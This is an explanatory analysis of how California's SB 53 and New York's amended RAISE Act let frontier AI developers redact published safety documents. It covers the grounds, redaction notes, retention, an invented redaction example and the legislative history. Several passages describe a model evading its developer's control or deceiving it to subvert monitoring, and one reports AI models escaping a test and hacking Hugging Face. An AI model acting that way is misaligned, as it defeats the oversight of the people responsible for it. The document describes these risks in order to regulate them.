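# Redactions in published AI safety documents under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

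## What the two laws make AI developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents. These documents cover the most serious dangers the models pose and what the company does to contain them. Both laws let companies redact parts of the documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or national security.

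Neither law specifies how safe a model has to be. Moses points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), an outline of the state's AI legislation, that no rule in California sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. The developer writes its own safety rules, publishes them, and then has to follow them. A redaction in the published documents therefore matters more than it would if the state had written the rules itself.

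The California legislature explained why it wanted the documents in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's archived copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53* (2025). It found that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a wider evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, or leave society open to serious harm if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to get evidence. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what they say. The American Enterprise Institute, a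 think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### How the laws came about and where they stand

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

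New York followed SB 53 closely, but in two steps. Its legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, as Touma reports in *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Three weeks later, state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed the December act's article and substituted a new one. The findings that precede the new article even repeat California's remark about AI's promise for wildfire forecasting. Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The bill also moved the start date from the ninetieth day after the original act became law to 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law.

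A federal law could still override both. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as covering state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under a federal framework. Moses adds that California's AI laws are among the targets of a Justice Department task force.

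None of this had stopped either law by mid-November 2026. SB 53 was still California's main statute on the subject. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that registration of large developers is already open. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

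### Which developers, and which dangers

Both laws define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by building on a model that began below it.

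A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, so a small laboratory inside a big corporate group counts as large. A start-up that has raised enough money for a huge training run but has sold little does not count as large, and its duties are much lighter.

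From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day require further legislation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI.

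The dangers that a developer has to write about are narrower than "AI safety" might suggest. In both laws a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of the forms on a closed list:

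- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Some risks do not count as catastrophic even when the potential harm is large enough. Developers need not count risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, risks from lawful federal government activity, or risks of harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

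In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Because the legal requirements are so narrow, a published framework can meet them and contain nothing about fraud, bias or a break-in that costs its victim a few million dollars.

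### The documents anyone can read

The central document is the frontier AI framework, and only large frontier developers owe one. The developer must write it, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. It has to cover ten matters, the same ten in both states:

1. how the developer builds national, international and industry standards into the framework;
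2. how it sets and assesses the thresholds that tell it whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. what mitigations it applies in the light of those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. how and when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a change to a model is big enough to need fresh disclosure;
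7. how it secures unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against unauthorised modification or transfer;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. what internal governance ensures that staff carry all this out;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the controls on it.

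New York requires more detail than California on each matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the official text of the equivalent section, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The change looks deliberate because New York altered little else in the section, and a framework of general statements of intent would be harder to defend under the New York wording. From January 2027, a developer that publishes one framework for both states will have to meet New York's standard.

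A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The justification may be the most revealing of the published documents, since a developer that loosens a commitment has to give a reason in writing. Because of the 30-day window, the public may not learn of a looser rule until weeks after the company has begun to work under it.

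The transparency report concerns a single model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish one before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For a smaller developer the contents are modest: the company's website, a way for a person to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would fit on a product page. A large developer has to add summaries of four further things:

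- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model.

Either kind of developer may fold the report into a system card, the longer technical document that AI companies customarily release alongside a model.

Large developers must publish much more than smaller ones, so disputes about redaction will mostly involve large developers. A smaller developer's report contains little that it could want to hide. The law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, so developers choose how much detail to include and can leave out information they would otherwise redact.

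Both laws prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead about its compliance with its own framework. These prohibitions do not cover statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

"Deploying" a model here means letting someone outside the company use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report on it. The public would have only the tenth item of the framework, which describes in general how the company manages the risks of internal use, and anything more specific would go to the state.

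### The filings that only the state receives

Both laws also require developers to submit filings that the public does not see. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

Both laws require every frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident", and both recognise four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

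The other kind of filing is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, and only large developers owe it. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) is stricter than California's text on timing:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
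| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| State's annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

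Both states exempt the incident reports and the internal-use reports from their public records laws. California's legislature justified the exemption by saying that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. At most, the public learns about the filings from the state's annual summary, which anonymises and aggregates incidents and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

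Incident reports go to state officials, and the law keeps them from everyone else. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, so competitors and attackers can read them, and some of what the laws require in them is sensitive. A full account of how a company guards its model weights, for example, would be useful to a thief. Both laws therefore let developers redact these documents, with a published note that describes and justifies each redaction. The developer writes the document, decides what to redact, and writes the note, which raises the question of whether it will remove more than it needs to.

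## The redaction clause, word by word

Each law deals with redaction in two sentences. California's are in section 22757.12(f) of its Business and Professions Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's are in section 1421(5) of its General Business Law. New York's legislature copied California's wording almost exactly. It wrote "such frontier developer" where California has "the frontier developer", and changed nothing that affects the meaning. The wording was still the same on 24 October 2026, when Public.Law last checked the text in its *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

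The first sentence of the clause allows a frontier developer that publishes documents to comply with the section to make redactions "that are necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another federal or state law. The second sentence requires a developer that redacts to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

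Two earlier texts help in interpreting this clause. They are the version of SB 1047 that the California legislature passed and Newsom vetoed (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)) and the original RAISE Act (AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025)). Both required a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the frontier AI framework, and both let the developer redact the published copy on different terms from today's.

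| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonably necessary" | "Necessary" | "Necessary" |
| Trade secrets | Yes, as Civil Code 3426.1 defines them | Yes, with a definition in the act | Yes, the developer's own, with no definition |
| Developer's cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |
| Public safety | Yes | Yes, so far as the developer can reasonably predict the risk | Yes |
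| US national security | No | No | Yes |
| Employee or customer privacy | No | Yes | No |
| Other law | Information confidential under state and federal law | Information that state or federal law makes confidential or otherwise controls | Anything necessary to comply with federal or state law |
| Published note on each redaction | No | No | Yes |
| Retention | Life of the model plus five years | Life of the model plus five years | Five years |

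### Who may redact, and from which documents

Any frontier developer may redact, whatever its revenue, without asking anyone first. Only the developer has this permission, so an outside evaluator whose findings appear in a transparency report cannot use the clause to remove a passage. The word "may" also means that the clause never requires a developer to redact, though another law might forbid publication.

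The clause covers documents that a developer "publishes" to comply with the section: the frontier AI framework, each modified version with its justification, and the transparency report. It does not cover incident reports to the state, which both laws deal with in a different section. It also does not cover summaries of risk from internal use. California's law requires these in the same section as the framework, but the developer "transmits" them to the Office of Emergency Services and does not publish them. New York's law requires them in a separate section, so the clause does not apply to them.

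The clause is harder to apply to system cards, because a developer may put its transparency report inside one, and the cards usually contain a good deal that neither law requires, such as coding scores or tests for political bias. If the whole card counts as a document published to comply with the law, a developer that blacks out a line about bias needs one of the listed grounds and must include a redaction note. If only the required parts count, it needs neither. The clause refers to "documents" rather than required information, which favours the wider reading. But the developer could have left the bias tests out of the card altogether, and it would be strange to treat it more harshly for publishing them with a line redacted.

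A developer that briefly summarises a long risk assessment in the material it must publish has not redacted anything, so it does not have to add a note about what the summary leaves out.

### "Necessary"

Neither law defines "necessary". The word looks stricter than SB 1047's "reasonably necessary", which could have covered a removal that a developer sensibly but mistakenly believed it had to make. "Necessary" on its own seems to mean that protecting the secret must actually require the removal. This may make little difference in practice, since a court might well allow a developer some margin for judgement under either wording. The developer also makes the initial judgement, and it knows far more than anyone else about how publication would harm it.

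Still, the word has to mean something, and it most naturally limits redactions in two ways. A redaction has to protect something, so a developer cannot redact what is already public. It should also remove no more than the protection requires. If one figure on a page is secret, the developer can remove the figure but not the whole page.

New York courts reason similarly about their own files. New York Appellate Digest's *Trade Secrets* reports that the First Department, a state appeals court, reversed a judge's sealing of an entire court record and held that redaction was the appropriate way to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The decision concerned public access to litigation and does not bind anyone interpreting the RAISE Act, but it suggests how a New York judge might react to a framework with a whole chapter missing.

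The clause also allows redactions only on the grounds it lists. A developer may not redact a passage because it is embarrassing, might help a plaintiff, or contains commercially sensitive information that is not a trade secret.

### Two tests for a trade secret

The two states could diverge on the meaning of "trade secret" because neither legislature defined it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* lists sixteen defined terms, and "trade secret" is not one of them. Earlier texts in both states did supply a definition. SB 1047 cited a section of California's Civil Code, and the original RAISE Act had its own long definition, close to the federal one in the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*. The amending bill from the New York State Senate repealed the article containing the RAISE Act's definition without replacing that definition.

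A California court would probably use the Civil Code anyway, since it is the definition the state already has. As FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* sets it out, section 3426.1(d) makes information a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

- it has actual or potential economic value of its own because the public, or others who could profit from it, do not generally know it;
- its owner makes efforts to keep it secret that are reasonable in the circumstances.

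The definition's examples include formulas, methods, techniques and processes, so almost any kind of information can qualify. The condition on value is harder to meet. Justia's *CACI No. 4402. “Trade Secret” Defined* (2007), the state's standard jury instruction, requires that the information had value because it was secret. A safety test that is expensive and extremely useful to the company that built it would still fail this condition if a rival would gain nothing by learning how it works.

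New York has no trade-secret statute. According to Digital Media Law Project's *Trade Secrets Law in New York*, its courts rely on earlier decisions and on a definition from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition a trade secret is a formula, process, device or compilation of information that a business uses, and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) confirms that New York courts still generally consider six factors. ALFA International's *Trade Secrets* gives them as follows:

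1. how far people outside the business know the information;
2. how far employees and others involved in the business know it;
3. what the business does to guard it;
4. how valuable it is to the business and its competitors;
5. how much effort or money the business spent developing it;
6. how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it.

New York's definition is narrower than California's in one respect that matters for AI testing, because it covers only information that the business uses continuously. Information about a single event does not count, even if it is valuable for a time. The Restatement's commentary gives the amount of a secret bid as an example.

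New York courts take the six factors from *Ashland Management Inc. v. Janien* (Simons, 1993), a case about a mathematical model called Alpha that an investment firm used to pick shares. The firm's promotional material disclosed the six financial criteria that Alpha used but not the calculations it applied to them. When a former employee developed his own model, the firm accused him of misappropriating its secrets. The trial court held that Alpha was not a trade secret, and the first appeals court affirmed the judgment with a minor modification. An AI developer that publishes the subjects of its safety tests but withholds the scoring method is in a similar position. The method may still be a trade secret, but the developer cannot prove that just by showing that it withheld the method.

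### A procedure, a threshold and a result

To see how the tests work, suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help an amateur plan a biological attack. The developer has a testing procedure (a set of tasks and a method of scoring them), a capability threshold (the score above which it applies stronger safeguards), and a test result (the score a particular model obtained).

The testing procedure has the best claim to being a trade secret. In California it counts as a method or process, and a competitor that obtained it could save the cost of designing its own. The developer would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the procedure secret, such as making outside testers sign confidentiality agreements. In New York the procedure meets the continuous-use requirement if the developer runs it on every new model, and the money spent on it counts in the developer's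 favour. The claim is weaker if the developer took most of the tasks from a public benchmark, because only its additions could then be secret and therefore candidates for redaction.

A capability threshold is a much weaker candidate for trade secret protection. The developer does use it continuously to decide what to release, but it is hard to see how a rival could make money from knowing another company's threshold. It might reveal what the developer expects its next model to be able to do, and in California even potential value is enough. But the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing their frameworks voluntarily, and a company that has published its thresholds cannot now claim that they are secret. Its better argument for redaction might be public safety, if the threshold is so specific that it identifies the difficult step in making a weapon.

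The two states could reach different answers on the test result. California's definition covers information of any kind, and a rival might profit from learning how capable an unreleased model is. In New York, a single score looks much like the amount of a secret bid, because it records one event and the developer does not keep using it in its business. A large collection of scores that engineers consult when they train later models would have a better chance of protection as a compilation.

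Timing also weakens the case for redacting the result. The transparency report comes out no later than the model, and once the model is out, outsiders may be able to run similar tests. The definition in the original RAISE Act excluded information that others could readily ascertain by proper means, which would have ruled out many scores for released models. California's definition has no such words, though New York's sixth factor addresses much the same issue. A score that depends on an unpublished procedure, or on a version of the model without its safeguards, would be harder for outsiders to reproduce, so its redaction would be easier to defend.

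A developer that publishes one document for both states needs each redaction to satisfy both laws. From January 2027, removing a test result that is a trade secret only in California would therefore be unwise. New York may yet define "trade secret" by regulation. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, while California's law gives its own agency no equivalent. A rule defining "trade secret" would seem to fall within that power. Without one, a New York court could apply the common-law test or borrow the federal definition, since the legislature did not specify which to use.

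### The other four grounds

Both laws allow redactions to protect "the frontier developer's" trade secrets, which excludes another company's secrets. The cybersecurity ground is also limited to the developer's own cybersecurity. It most obviously applies to the part of the framework on securing model weights, where the name of an access system or the location of a server could help an intruder, but a statement that the company encrypts its weights hardly could.

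It is less clear whether a developer can redact details of its internal controls to protect cybersecurity. A framework must also describe how the developer manages the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. A detailed description might help a model do that if it ended up in the model's training data or the model found it on the web. This threat comes from the developer's own product rather than an intruder, and neither law defines "cybersecurity" in a way that settles whether it counts. The developer could probably rely on public safety instead.

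The clause doesn't specify whose "public safety" is meant, so the developer may redact to protect anyone's. The danger also need not reach the level of a catastrophic risk. A developer could remove a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards even if the likely result were a few injuries rather than fifty deaths. The original RAISE Act allowed such redactions only to the extent that the developer could reasonably predict the risk. The present laws dropped that limit but still require redactions to be "necessary". That is harder to show for the fact that a model can supply a dangerous recipe than for the recipe itself, because people who know about the weakness can prepare for it.

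The national security ground covers only the United States. If a test with the British government produced information that could harm only Britain, the developer would need another ground for redacting it. A developer can use the national security ground even if no federal agency has classified the information or asked the developer to withhold it. If the information is classified, the developer can generally rely on compliance with federal law, so the national security ground matters most for information that no law forbids the developer to publish. In those cases, the developer has to assess the danger to the country for itself.

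The last ground for redaction is compliance with "any federal or state law." This includes the laws of all fifty states but not foreign law, so a European confidentiality rule would not qualify. Neither would a confidentiality agreement with a supplier, because a contract is not a law. The original RAISE Act allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers. Now the developer would have to point to a privacy statute that prevents publication, or write the document without naming the person.

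### What the redaction note must contain

SB 53 introduced the redaction note, which gives readers some basis for judging a redaction. Under the two older texts, the public would have seen a redacted document with no explanation, though state officials could have obtained a fuller copy on request.

The developer must describe the "character" of the redaction and its "justification", but neither law elaborates on these terms. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, and arguably also the amount. "Justification" should at least identify the ground for the redaction, and since the ground applies only to necessary redactions, the note should also indicate why this information needs protection. The note must appear "in any published version" of the document. A developer that posts its framework both as a web page and as a downloadable file must therefore include the note in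 both, and a separate letter to a regulator does not meet the requirement.

The developer must describe its redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". DWT paraphrases this as "where possible", which is looser than the clause itself. Busy lawyers or a close release date might make it impossible to write careful notes, but these are not concerns that justify redaction, so they do not excuse a vague note. The developer may withhold a detail from the description only if that detail would itself endanger the trade secret, the security interest or whatever else the redaction protects.

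The wording does not rule out a developer hiding the fact that it removed anything. Neither law requires a black bar, a gap or any other mark where the text used to be. Readers learn about the redaction from the required note describing it, but if the concern behind the redaction permits no note at all, the developer does not have to provide one. For example, if a federal agency helped test a model and the agency's involvement was itself classified, even "we removed one sentence for reasons of national security" might reveal too much.

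Such cases should be rare. It is hard to think of a trade secret that a company would lose by admitting it had one. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the note "we removed part of our scoring method", since every competitor already assumes the method exists. Acknowledging most cybersecurity redactions would reveal just as little. "To the extent" also implies degree, so if a full description is dangerous, the developer should omit the description entirely only if a partial one would be dangerous too. On the better reading, a developer may conceal a redaction only when revealing that it exists would itself do the harm, which in practice means redactions made for national security or under laws that forbid a company to acknowledge something.

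The rule against false statements gives some further protection, because a framework that looks complete but has had a crucial qualification removed could mislead readers about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The original RAISE Act prohibited materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the safety documents, but in the current text from the New York State Senate, as in California's law, the prohibition covers only a "statement". A regulator would have to discover that a passage had been removed, then argue that its removal made the surrounding text misleading.

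### Five years from when?

A developer that redacts must keep the unredacted information "for five years". Neither law specifies when the five years begin. They could run from the day the developer created the information or the day it published the redacted document. Publication is the more natural choice, because the duty arises only if the developer redacts, and the public has no redacted document until then.

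A hypothetical example shows how much this matters and how far the rule has changed. On 1 December 2026, a developer writes a paragraph about its testing. On 1 March 2027, it deploys a model and publishes the framework covering it, with that paragraph redacted. It withdraws the model from all use on 1 March 2033.

| Rule | The developer may delete the paragraph after |
|---|---|
| Present laws, counting from when the developer wrote the paragraph | 1 December 2031 |
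| Present laws, counting from publication | 1 March 2032 |
| SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act | 1 March 2038 |

Under the present laws, the developer could delete the paragraph a year before withdrawing the model. If the model helped someone cause a disaster in the summer of 2032, investigators might find that the original account of its testing no longer existed, even though customers were still using the model. Either of the older texts would have required the developer to keep the paragraph for about another five and a half years.

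When the developer publishes the framework on the day it deploys the model, the old retention period is longer than the new one by the time the model spends in service. That could be ten years for a model that stays in use for a decade. If the developer retires the model after eighteen months, the difference is only eighteen months, and five years of retention still leaves reasonable time for an investigation. The original RAISE Act would sometimes have required longer retention than SB 1047 because it counted the developer's own use of a model as deployment. If a company stopped selling a model but kept using it internally, the five years would not yet have started.

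Annual reviews may restart the five years. If the developer in the example publishes a revised framework on 1 March 2028 and redacts the same paragraph again, that is a new published version with a redaction, so the period arguably ends on 1 March 2033. A cautious developer would count from the last version in which the redaction appeared. Keeping a few extra pages takes almost no storage. The legal risk is more serious, because a court can order a company to produce documents it has kept.

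The present duty also covers less. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required the developer to keep a complete unredacted protocol, with the dates of every revision. Both also required records of its tests and their results, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. The current laws require the developer to keep only "the unredacted information". If a developer never put a test record into a published document, it has not redacted that record, so the clause does not require the developer to keep it.

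### An invented paragraph, redacted

The following paragraph is invented, as is the developer. It contains something for each of the five grounds.

> *This example is invented.* Volunteers with no scientific training use each new model to plan a biological attack, and we score the plans against 212 items. We list the ten items that count most toward the score below. Earlier models helped the volunteers most at the second and fifth stages of the plan. We store the weights of any model that exceeds our threshold on a separate cluster, which staff enter through two gateway machines at our Nevada office. A federal laboratory has told us which tasks resemble a plot it is following, and we count those tasks double. Our nuclear tests use technical data about the five components listed below. Federal export rules forbid us to publish that data. Two of our reviewers considered the threshold too lenient,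 but we kept it.

The table gives a possible redaction under each ground, with one note that would probably satisfy the law and one that gives the reader almost no information. All the examples are invented. Neither legislature set a standard for the notes beyond "character and justification", so calling a note "adequate" is a judgement about what those words require.

| Ground | What the developer removes | Adequate note | Empty note |
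|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The ten items and their weights | "We removed ten scoring items and their weights. We developed them ourselves and keep them confidential, and competitors could copy them to save the cost of building their own test." | "Proprietary information removed." |
| Cybersecurity | The number and location of the gateway machines | "We removed two details of how staff reach the model weights, because they would show an intruder where to attack." | "Removed for security reasons." |
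| Public safety | The numbers of the two stages | "We removed the stages at which models gave the most help. Someone planning an attack could use this to decide when to consult a model." | "Sensitive content removed." |
| National security | The sentence about the federal laboratory | "We removed one sentence about how we weight certain tasks. A fuller description could harm national security." | "Redacted." |
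| Other law | The list of five components | "We removed a list of technical data that federal export rules prohibit us from publishing." | "Removed on legal advice." |

From the empty notes alone, a reader cannot tell whether any of the grounds applies. "Proprietary" is broader than "trade secret" and could describe anything the company owns. "Security reasons" could refer to the security of the company's computers, the public or the country. "Legal advice" does not identify a law, and lawyers often advise silence even when no law requires it.

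The adequate notes are hardly longer, and none of them reveals what it protects. The national security note is the least informative, which the exception in the clause allows. Mentioning the laboratory or the plot might alert the plotters, so the developer may leave out both. The developer can still say that a sentence is missing and roughly what it was about. If even mentioning task weights were dangerous, the developer could shorten the note further.

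The grounds also limit how much the developer may take out of each sentence. The ten scoring items may well be trade secrets, since the developer uses them on every model and a rival could copy them. Redacting the total of 212 is much harder to defend, because nobody could reconstruct the test from it. The developer may hide where its gateway machines are but would struggle to justify hiding that it keeps the weights on a separate cluster.

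No ground for redaction covers the final sentence. The reviewers' objection reveals no method that a competitor could use and would not help an attacker. The developer would want to remove it only because it looks bad. Once the sentence is in the framework, the developer may not lawfully redact it. But the developer could leave it out of the draft, and because nothing would have been redacted, the clause would not require a note or require the developer to keep the sentence. New York's requirement that a framework describe matters "in detail" may discourage some omissions of this sort, but it probably would not prevent this one, since a developer can describe in detail how it sets a threshold without recording who disagreed.

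## The case that the clause strikes a workable balance

Supporters of SB 53 want developers to decide what to redact and then explain their decisions publicly. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the July 2025 press release announcing the publication duty, Wiener said the bill "strikes the right balance between boosting innovation and establishing guardrails". Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill with fellow advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security California Action, praised it as a "low-burden transparency and reporting regime" in a letter that appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

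Most of these supporters were defending the whole bill and mentioned redaction only in passing. The fullest reasoning is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a group of academics and policy experts that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify", in which the state draws on what developers know about their own technology but makes sure that others can check their claims. The group finished the report three weeks before the clause appeared and did not endorse any bill, but Wiener drew on its recommendations.

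Some of the supporters' arguments justify redaction for security but not for trade secrets.

### Details that would help an attacker

Even the bill's opponents accepted the security argument. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to publishing detailed cybersecurity practices, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July. They compared it to a bank posting online a blueprint of its security cameras, its guards' protocols and how often it empties the vault.

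The committee's analysis also describes a classroom exercise at MIT that shows the danger from weapons. Students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to make them and find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. A developer that published the full transcript of such a test would help the next person to try it. But the committee told legislators what the students had achieved without naming the pathogens or the companies. The security argument therefore justifies removing a few details from a test report, but it rarely justifies removing the finding itself.

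Bommasani and colleagues similarly think developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should take care with specific vulnerabilities. They also point out that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) can often be reused against other companies' models. A developer that published a working jailbreak could therefore endanger its competitors' users as well as its own.

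However, they do not want vulnerabilities to stay secret forever. They recommend warning the companies that can fix a flaw before disclosing it more widely, and reject "security through obscurity". The trade groups quoted the advice about careful disclosure in their letter but stopped just before that sentence. On this reasoning, a redaction that hides a fixable flaw should last only until someone fixes it. The clause sets no end date, although a developer that redacted the flaw again in a later version, after it was fixed, would struggle to show that this was still "necessary". Instructions for making a weapon such as a pathogen can reasonably stay redacted indefinitely, because nobody can patch a pathogen.

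None of this supports allowing redactions to protect trade secrets. A scoring method could be worth millions to a rival without helping a terrorist. Some test questions might be both valuable and dangerous, but the developer could already redact those to protect public safety.

### The bargain over commercial secrets

Wiener's press release said that companies would publish their documents "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", a phrase he also used in his statements to the Assembly committee. The political argument for allowing redaction is that, after the veto of SB 1047, a publication duty could pass only if companies could keep their secrets.

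Anthropic's position fits this account. In its July 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, the company supported publishing safety frameworks "subject to reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information". The proposal would have let companies redact confidential business information as well as trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, which does not list confidential business information as a ground for redaction.

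The legislative record suggests that the redaction clause was only a small part of the bargain. The July text that introduced the publication duty already contained the clause, with today's grounds and redaction note. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition then asked that developers also be allowed to redact "other confidential or proprietary information". Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that the note could inadvertently expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. Lawmakers left the grounds and the note unchanged but made large concessions elsewhere, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September in its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

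| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes each matter "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Transparency report | Results of risk assessments, with the reasoning behind them | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Summaries go confidentially to the state |
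| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law | The same |
| Redaction note | Yes | Yes |

Industry thus won the right to publish less, which reduced its need to redact. The coalition thanked lawmakers for requiring less detail but said it would still oppose the bill unless they amended it further. It argued that making developers justify redactions was "less effective" than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information.

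The votes also show that publication was controversial even with the clause in place. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, when the bill contained no publication duty. It approved the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill might have lost more votes without protection for trade secrets, but no one can know how many.

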